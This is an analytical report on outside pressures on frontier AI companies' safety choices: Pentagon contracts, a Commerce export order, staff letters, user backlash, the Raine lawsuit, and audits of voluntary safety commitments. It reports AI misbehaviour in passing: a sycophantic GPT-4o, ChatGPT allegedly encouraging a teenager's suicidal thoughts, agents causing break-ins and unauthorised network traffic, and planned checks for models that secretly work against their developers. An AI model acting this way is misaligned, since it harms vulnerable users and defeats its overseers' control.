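A supplier might also cut off a tool in the middle of an operation. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Writing for a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this risk creates for commanders.

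During the lawsuits, Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and the government dropped its claim that the company could suddenly cut off the model. Amodei had also confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation in question. Anthropic still trains each new model, and might make the next one refuse a task that the current one accepts. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, but a test can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations.

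Dependence on the supplier is a more serious problem. Hegseth allowed six months to replace Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) found the work still unfinished in mid-September, although the Pentagon said in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A supplier this hard to replace has influence even if it never interferes with the software. This is a strong argument for using several suppliers or refusing Anthropic's terms, but it does not justify punishing Anthropic's unrelated business.

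### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Models like Claude make mistakes that their developers cannot fully predict or explain, and nobody can take back a strike on the wrong target. People normally expect a company to say so when it knows its product is unfit for a purpose. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

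Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy some personal data, such as location records, without a warrant, but the labour needed to analyse it used to limit what they could do with it. If an analyst needs eight hours to turn one person's records into a profile, a million profiles would take 4,000 analysts a full year. A model could write them in days. Each purchase might be lawful, and "all lawful uses" would then permit profiling on this scale, even though Congress never considered it.

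The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should close such gaps, and that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation because the next supplier may not ask for the same terms. Anthropic answers that Congress had not yet closed them. The company was also not trying to stop the Pentagon from buying from other suppliers.

Anthropic's restrictions cover less than the public argument suggested. They do not protect foreigners from surveillance, and they allow largely automated weapons as long as a person decides to attack. The military used Claude in its intervention in Venezuela in January 2026 and in the war with Iran. During that war, a strike on a school in Minab killed 156 people, including 120 children, according to Amnesty International. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in choosing targets. He said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used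 Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have broken its rules.

His answer is consistent with the contract. It also shows that the limit on weapons would do little to prevent a mistaken strike if a person approves targets a model has suggested, particularly with little time to check them. Because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, it cannot learn from such mistakes unless the military tells it about them.

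Michael still described the restrictions as much broader in November. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he says that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. According to Lin's ruling, which draws on the emails between the two sides, only two limits remained by the time the talks failed. Michael may have had the earlier terms in mind.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

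OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work late on 27 February, a few hours after Hegseth's post. Altman had told his staff that he shared Anthropic's two limits. The contract as first signed nevertheless let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. According to the excerpts that OpenAI published the next day, it added these conditions:

- The models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.
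- They would not make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserved for a person.
- Intelligence work involving private information would follow existing surveillance law, and the Pentagon would not use the models for "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information.
- The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved.

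The first condition forbade very little, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review by senior officials but does not require a person to approve each attack. The third condition had the gap that worried Anthropic, because it relied on existing law to define what was acceptable. OpenAI replied that the contract held the Pentagon to the rules as they stood, even if they were later loosened. That would protect against future changes in the law but would leave its present gaps open.

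Running the models only in the cloud was a stronger safeguard, since a drone that must work without a connection needs its software on board. OpenAI's filters would also give the company technical control that Anthropic lacked over the models it supplied to the military. The Pentagon thus accepted from OpenAI a form of supplier control that it had called an unacceptable danger in Anthropic's case, which makes it less likely that fear of such control was the main reason for blacklisting Anthropic. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance within days, after a backlash from employees and users.

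xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, before the deadline Hegseth gave Anthropic, and is not known to have asked for any limits. Google signed in April. *The Information* reported that its contract permitted "any lawful government purpose". It stated that the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. The words resemble Anthropic's two limits, but a statement of what a product is meant for is much weaker than a promise not to use it in another way.

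### The order against "woke AI"

The government has also used its purchasing power to influence models' answers. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideology that distorts models' output. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

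The order applies only to models that the government buys, but a company may prefer to adjust a single model for all its customers. Guidance issued that December directed agencies to write the principles into their contracts. Sellers could show that they complied by describing how they instruct and test their models, without handing over the models.

Companies responded mainly by measuring political bias and publishing the results. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, on its own test, its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than earlier models. Anthropic released a test of even-handedness in November, and Claude scored about as well on it as Gemini and Grok and better than GPT-5. Neither company was a neutral judge of its own model, although Anthropic published its method so others could repeat the test.

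The order's effect on the models themselves is harder to show. OpenAI had already added a commitment to political neutrality to its published rules for model behaviour in February 2025, and Meta announced in April that it was reducing a left-wing lean in its models. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since 2024. xAI's changes to Grok in early July also came before the order. Conservative complaints were common well before the order, so companies could have been responding to the same political mood that led to it. The order may better explain why they published their measurements that autumn, when agencies were about to ask for evidence.

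### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner in California access to a controlled technology can count as exporting it. Anthropic said the order was so broad that it had to switch off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

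Commerce withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter to Anthropic, which said the company no longer needed a licence to export either model or share it with foreigners.

The order therefore explains why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The company switched the model off on the day of the order, and *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could choose only how to comply, so the shutdown should not count as a voluntary safety decision, unlike the company's earlier choice to withhold Mythos.

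It is much less clear why Commerce issued the order. The government cited national security but did not publish the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Officials had a plausible security reason, because Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Agencies had also been working with Anthropic on an earlier Mythos model since April, which doesn't suggest that the government wanted to punish the company. On the other hand, Anthropic, which was already in court against the government, received an order, while OpenAI received only a request that month to delay GPT-5.6. The two models may have posed different risks, so this comparison doesn't establish the motive.

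### China

Chinese developers face stronger and more permanent pressure, because the state decides whether they may offer a chatbot to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could undermine state power or national unity. Developers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a test set out in a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set it ought to answer. Models such as DeepSeek's accordingly decline to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Officials also influence how companies build their models. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's,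 and that technical problems with those chips then delayed it. Chinese companies have little prospect of defeating their government in court, as American companies sometimes do and Anthropic did in August.

### What the pressure changed at each company

The Pentagon got Anthropic to give up most of its military restrictions in late 2025. Anthropic made the change after the Pentagon demanded it, and the change appears in the court record as a concession in their talks. But Anthropic wanted the work and might have relaxed some of its terms anyway.

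Anthropic kept the remaining two limits despite the ultimatum. Few decisions by an AI company offer better evidence of conviction, because Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars and could not have known that a judge would suspend the bans a month later. Its rapid growth afterwards does not lessen the risk it took, though its leaders may have expected some benefit from a reputation for principle.

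At OpenAI, the pressure may have affected the wording of the contract more than the decision to work with the military. The company had dropped its general ban on military uses two years before Hegseth's order. Altman said he agreed with Anthropic's limits, then signed a contract that allowed all lawful uses. He may have given in to avoid what happened to Anthropic, or he may have thought that the law and OpenAI's technical controls were enough. He later admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal.

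Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons eleven months before Hegseth's order, so the order cannot have caused that decision. The order could have influenced the contract Google signed in April 2026, after it had seen what happened to a company that insisted on firm limits. There is no sign that the pressure changed anything at xAI, since the company is not known to have had restrictions that the Pentagon wanted it to drop.

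Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all faced the same demand, and only Anthropic refused it. Government pressure made refusal expensive but did not determine how each company responded. It may have had more effect by discouraging the other three from asking for stricter limits. Anthropic's lawsuit made its emails with the Pentagon public, but nobody outside the other companies can see whether they proposed such limits and then withdrew them.

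## Pressure from employees, users and the public

Employees and users can leave an AI company or embarrass it, though they can't blacklist it as the Pentagon did. Most research on this kind of pressure is about consumer boycotts and shareholder campaigns at ordinary companies.

### When companies give way

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 gave in to the boycotters' demands, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, and coverage had more effect on companies whose reputation had recently fallen. An earlier fall in sales made no clear difference.

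A boycott may not need to reduce sales to influence a company. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King describes purchase records showing that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought as much as people who had not supported it. He thinks companies respond to the bad publicity.

The 37% success rate probably overstates how often boycotts succeed, because the sample includes only campaigns that a national newspaper covered. Some concessions are also small. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) gives the example of Toyota, which withdrew a television advertisement that campaigners called racist and promised to spend 35% more with minority businesses. An AI company may give up far more by withholding a finished model.

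Companies can also respond by publicizing their good works. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, looked at 221 cases in which a listed company faced a boycott. They counted the company's press releases about such work, including disaster relief and support for schools, in the six months before and after the boycott was announced. They paired each company with an unboycotted one of similar size and reputation. The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the others' fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Each further newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of these releases by 12%.

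None of the press releases issued after a boycott began mentioned the boycott, and they were no more likely than earlier ones to announce a donation. McDonnell and King did not track whether the companies changed the practice that people objected to, so the study does not show that companies publicized good news instead of reforming. It does suggest that good news from a company after a scandal is poor evidence that it has reformed.

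Shareholders and regulators can get companies to disclose more. *Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies after shareholders filed resolutions against them or others in their industry. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, even when the regulation targeted a different industry. Pressure on one AI company might therefore influence its rivals too.

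In *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) found that environmental proposals from shareholders led companies to disclose more about their climate risks, especially when the proposals came from long-term institutional investors. To rule out the possibility that activists had simply chosen companies that were about to disclose anyway, the researchers examined campaigns in which one investor sent the same proposal to every company in its portfolio, and the result held.

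However, it is easier for a company to disclose information than to change its business. In 2021 the US markets regulator unexpectedly let more shareholder proposals on climate come to a vote. Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues (2026) found that high-emitting companies then talked more with campaigners, but found no evidence that the companies cut their emissions or even pledged to. If AI companies behave similarly, public pressure will more readily get them to publish safety policies than to delay a profitable model.

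### What gives researchers leverage

Employees have leverage over frontier AI companies because few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals compete hard for them. Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. Researchers can also change employers quickly, because California, where many of them work, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. They also know things outsiders don't, such as which tests a model failed, so journalists and lawmakers take their warnings seriously. OpenAI's staff showed how strong this leverage is in 2023 when they forced the board to take Altman back, though they were not pushing for more caution.

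An employee who objects alone can lose a lot. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over about four years. An engineer with $8 million of shares vesting in equal monthly instalments over four years gives up $5 million by resigning after 18 months.

Confidentiality terms can prevent departing employees from sharing what they know. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms soon after the news site Vox reported them and said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Former employees must still keep trade secrets. A researcher who can't say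 which test a model failed can give only a general warning, which a company can easily dismiss.

Researchers would also lose leverage if AI systems took over much of their work, because their leaving would then harm the company less.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's staff learned in early 2018 that their company was working on it. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

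On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Six days later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Pressure from staff very probably caused Google's decision. It came within weeks of their letter, and the pledge closely matched their second demand. The decision also cost Google little at the time. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million. Leaked emails suggested that such work might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been only about 0.2% of the company's 2018 revenue.

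Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. By then its rivals were selling to the military and its own employees had lost much of their influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers over protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In May about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and *Time* magazine reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. Google had also cut thousands of jobs since 2018, so a threat to resign carried less weight. Its leaders may have changed their minds about defence work for other reasons, but they had less to fear from their staff when they dropped the pledge.

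### The revision of OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In February 2026, after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to reject the same demand. It argued that developers had leverage over the Pentagon because there were few frontier models, but only if they acted together. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to support Anthropic's two limits.

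xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February. Users reacted the next day. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans removed ChatGPT's app from their phones at almost four times the previous day's rate. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Campaigners called for a boycott, and some of OpenAI's own staff criticised the deal in public.

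On 2 March Altman announced new wording and admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The amended contract barred the intentional use of OpenAI's models for surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Altman also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the models without a further agreement.

The backlash is by far the best explanation for the change. It came between the first and second versions, and the clause on purchased data closed the gap that critics had pointed out. Users and staff were complaining at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. The Pentagon also had to agree to the new wording. It had just blacklisted Anthropic and may have been unwilling to lose another supplier within a week.

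The revision was narrower than the open letter's demand. The word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, and the new wording did not address autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned a few days later over both issues. OpenAI is not known to have loosened the terms since, but it has published only excerpts of the contract, and outsiders cannot see how the military uses the models.

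This episode fits King's research well. OpenAI gave way within three days, during intense coverage, before anyone could know whether the lost users would come back.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to build the means to coordinate the pace of AI development. Counts of its signatories range from more than 1,100 to more than 1,300, probably because people kept signing. Google employees in 2018 had asked their own company to give up a contract, but the new letter's main demand was directed at the government, so people could sign it without opposing their employer's plans.

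By early December, the government had not done what they asked. The letter may have influenced the companies more, since Amodei published his plan for a coordinated slowdown two months later under almost the same title.

The employees' letter and Amodei's essay could have had a common cause, because the reasons he gave for changing his mind, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could equally have persuaded the employees. The letter could still have made the essay easier to write, because it showed Amodei that many researchers would accept slower progress. That matters to a chief executive who worries that the best people will leave for a faster rival.

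Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the week before the essay appeared and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, weeks before Anthropic's listing made many of his colleagues rich. His warning therefore cost him much more than a signature would have, which is good evidence that he believed it, but not that he was right about the danger.

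No safety decision is known to have changed because he left. Amodei's essay came too soon afterwards for the resignation to have prompted such a detailed plan, though the resignation could have affected when the essay was published. A company can replace one researcher, and a researcher who leaves can no longer object to later decisions from inside.

OpenAI's employees had more success that year with a smaller demand, when their protests led Brockman to withdraw his promised second donation to Leading the Future. Brockman could grant that request alone and would save $25 million by doing so, whereas a coordinated slowdown needs the agreement of several companies and at least one government.

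### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They asked for damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

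OpenAI admitted the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would soon introduce parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering.

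OpenAI had begun some of this work before the lawsuit, announcing on 4 August that it was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress. The announcement did not include parental controls, which the Raines asked for and OpenAI promised on the day they sued. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children on 11 September, too late to have caused the promise, though it may have sped up the work.

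Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced new protections for teenagers in October 2024, on the day a mother sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son. A year later, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

OpenAI kept its stricter settings for teenagers, and in January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages so that it could apply them automatically. But it had already announced that it would relax the rules for most adults. On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the lawsuit, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and that it could now loosen those restrictions because it had reduced the serious risks.

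OpenAI published figures to support this later that month. By its own measure, a model update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. It also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In court, it denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

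The lawsuit probably changed a safety decision where general criticism had not, because it concerned a specific harm that a company could reduce without delaying its next model. A grieving family also attracts the kind of coverage that King found effective, but no family can bring such a case over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### When users want the less safe model

The model in the Raine case was GPT-4o, which many users loved. OpenAI updated it in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and approve of bad ideas. The company explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly wrong, but users in small trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

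User demand can affect a model's behaviour even without a campaign. Suppose that 55% of people prefer a flattering version of a model, and that this version seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 20,000 people would show a clear preference for it and include perhaps two cases of harm. The ratings would probably not reveal those cases, since a person harmed by flattery may still press thumbs-up.

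On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. On one of OpenAI's tests, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. The protests kept a more flattering model in service, although OpenAI had removed it mainly to simplify its product rather than for safety reasons.

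OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite new protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though at ChatGPT's size that meant hundreds of thousands of people. The Raines had sued less than three weeks after OpenAI first tried to remove the model. The company was therefore under pressure from a family that wanted stricter safeguards and from customers who wanted the old model, and it made some concessions to both.

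### Public fear and data centres

In the 2026 polls, public opinion is clearest on data centres. *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (凤凰网, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from May in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and about a quarter supported one. In a Heatmap News poll, 75% opposed one near their home. The poll also found 61% strongly opposed, though it is unclear whether that means 61% of opponents or of everyone asked. A year earlier, 43% were in favour and 42% against.

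People may oppose a data centre without worrying about AI safety. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* recounts how Sherrod Brown talked about land, water and electricity prices in his Senate campaign in Ohio. Other surveys are more relevant to AI safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if these slowed development, and the 2026 exit poll found that most voters were pessimistic about AI.

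Politicians responded to public opposition to data centres. By August, candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against them, according to CNN figures that Engadget cites. That month Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order setting strict standards for new data centres, according to 杨 in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*. Investors, too, repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief how slower construction would affect the company.

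According to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company's brand faced "heightened scrutiny" over its effects on society, the environment and safety. The prospectus also described opposition to data centres as increasingly organised. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* found that the prospectus of SpaceX, which had listed a few months earlier, warned of a backlash against Grok's offensive images but apparently not of opposition to AI itself. Both companies faced much the same public, so the difference probably reflects how each chose to present itself to investors.

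Anthropic also acted on the risk by expanding its network of data centres abroad to depend less on the United States, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. This protects its supply of computing power from opposition by American voters but doesn't address their reasons for objecting.

There is little sign that fear among the general public has changed a decision about training or releasing a frontier model. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins by its own agents, and Amodei attributed Anthropic's delay to security and alignment. Fear has more visibly affected what companies say, including their calls for regulation before and after the elections. It may still influence safety decisions through the lawmakers frightened voters elect.

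Local opposition could slow AI development more directly. Raimonde reports that in September Oracle declared that events beyond its control were disrupting a New Mexico data-centre project meant to supply OpenAI, after environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had made it harder to secure power. If enough projects fail, companies will have less computing power for training, whatever their leaders think about the danger of AI. But companies would then have to choose between training new models, serving customers and testing for safety, and the residents who blocked the data centres would have no say in which of these is cut.

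## Voluntary safety commitments and how far companies keep them

Frontier AI companies have often answered public alarm and the threat of regulation by promising to be careful. They have made five main sets of voluntary commitments since 2023.

| Commitment | Date | Companies | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 to July 2024 | 16, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI | Test models before release, guard them against theft and report their limits |
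| Frontier safety frameworks | From September 2023 | 12 by the end of 2025 | Apply stated safeguards when a model reaches stated levels of capability |
| Seoul commitments | From May 2024 | 20, including all five leading frontier companies | Publish a framework, and hold back any model whose severe risks the company cannot control |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outside assessors employee-like access |
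| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |

### What the companies signed

The 2023 White House commitments cover the most ground. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out, the companies promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave before its release (red-teaming);
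- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
- publish each model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

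The seven companies that signed in July 2023 limited these promises to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. A company could therefore have released a model equal to GPT-4 without testing it and without breaking them. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's current best. Apple joined in July 2024. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they lasted longer than President Biden's executive order on AI.

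The Seoul commitments were narrower but stricter. Each company promised to publish a framework by a February 2025 summit in Paris, setting its own threshold for when a severe risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the model's risk below that threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, but six others had not. The six included the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Neither had published a full framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

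xAI did publish a framework. Its draft set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. In July, between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests were above the draft's thresholds. The order of events suggests that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had passed them, though no public document confirms this. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits), despite having promised to share its test results.

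The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 says less about particular dangers and more about who should check the company's work. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems;
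- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or delay a model. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor, give it an easy task and still comply with the accord. But the accord includes xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments, and those commitments did not require anyone to check whether companies kept them.

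### From "employee-like access" to a pilot

OpenAI announced its first four assessors two months after Altman's pledge. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the task, the firms can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway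 through training.

The assessors would still see much less than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

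Access to messages and informal conversations matters because assessors don't always know what to ask for. An assessor who could read OpenAI engineers' messages might have asked in May about the unauthorised network traffic that the company understood only in July. With only a set of agreed files, the assessor would have had to suspect the problem first.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under. This is a useful protection because, if OpenAI withholds something important, outsiders should at least be able to learn that the assessment was incomplete.

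Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked it to the White House accord, which calls only for independent assessments, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz fears the company is retreating to the weaker commitment. After two months, it is too early to call the pledge broken, and OpenAI describes this as a first phase. A fairer test would be whether the next phase gives assessors access to staff and their messages.

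California sued OpenAI at about the time of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its AI. The lawsuit probably didn't prompt the programme, since OpenAI must have begun negotiating with the four organisations before it was filed. ITPro gives a broader explanation that fits the timing better, which is political pressure after the summer's incidents.

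### Three audits

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023. Stelling and colleagues examined what companies commit to in their frontier safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded safety practices more generally.

| Company | White House promises, to the end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
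|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Lowest score of any company | 13% (Apple) | 8% (Cohere) | F (Mistral) |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% measure different things. Wang and colleagues, who gave it 83%, credited companies for taking at least a minimal step towards a loosely worded promise. Stelling and colleagues, who gave it 33%, compared companies' written policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

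### Evidence that companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For example, the promise about model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. A company received a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

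The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did much better than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

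Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Wang and colleagues give the average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is compatible with their results for individual companies. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

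Some points were easy to get. A company that made no sound or image models automatically met all four indicators on marking AI-generated content, which are worth 13% of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

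The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company can score zero despite protecting its weights well if it publishes nothing about how it does so, or score well by describing good security that it neglects in practice. Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, because a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

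### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies find, analyse and reduce risks and decide who is responsible. They gave a firm "we will" more credit than "we may consider". The median score was 18%. Companies could raise it to 54% by adopting the best provision from any of the frameworks on each criterion.

Several gaps were common to nearly all the frameworks:

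- Companies described almost no process for discovering kinds of danger they had not already listed.
- No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.
- Plans for preventing loss of control over a model mostly described research still to be done.
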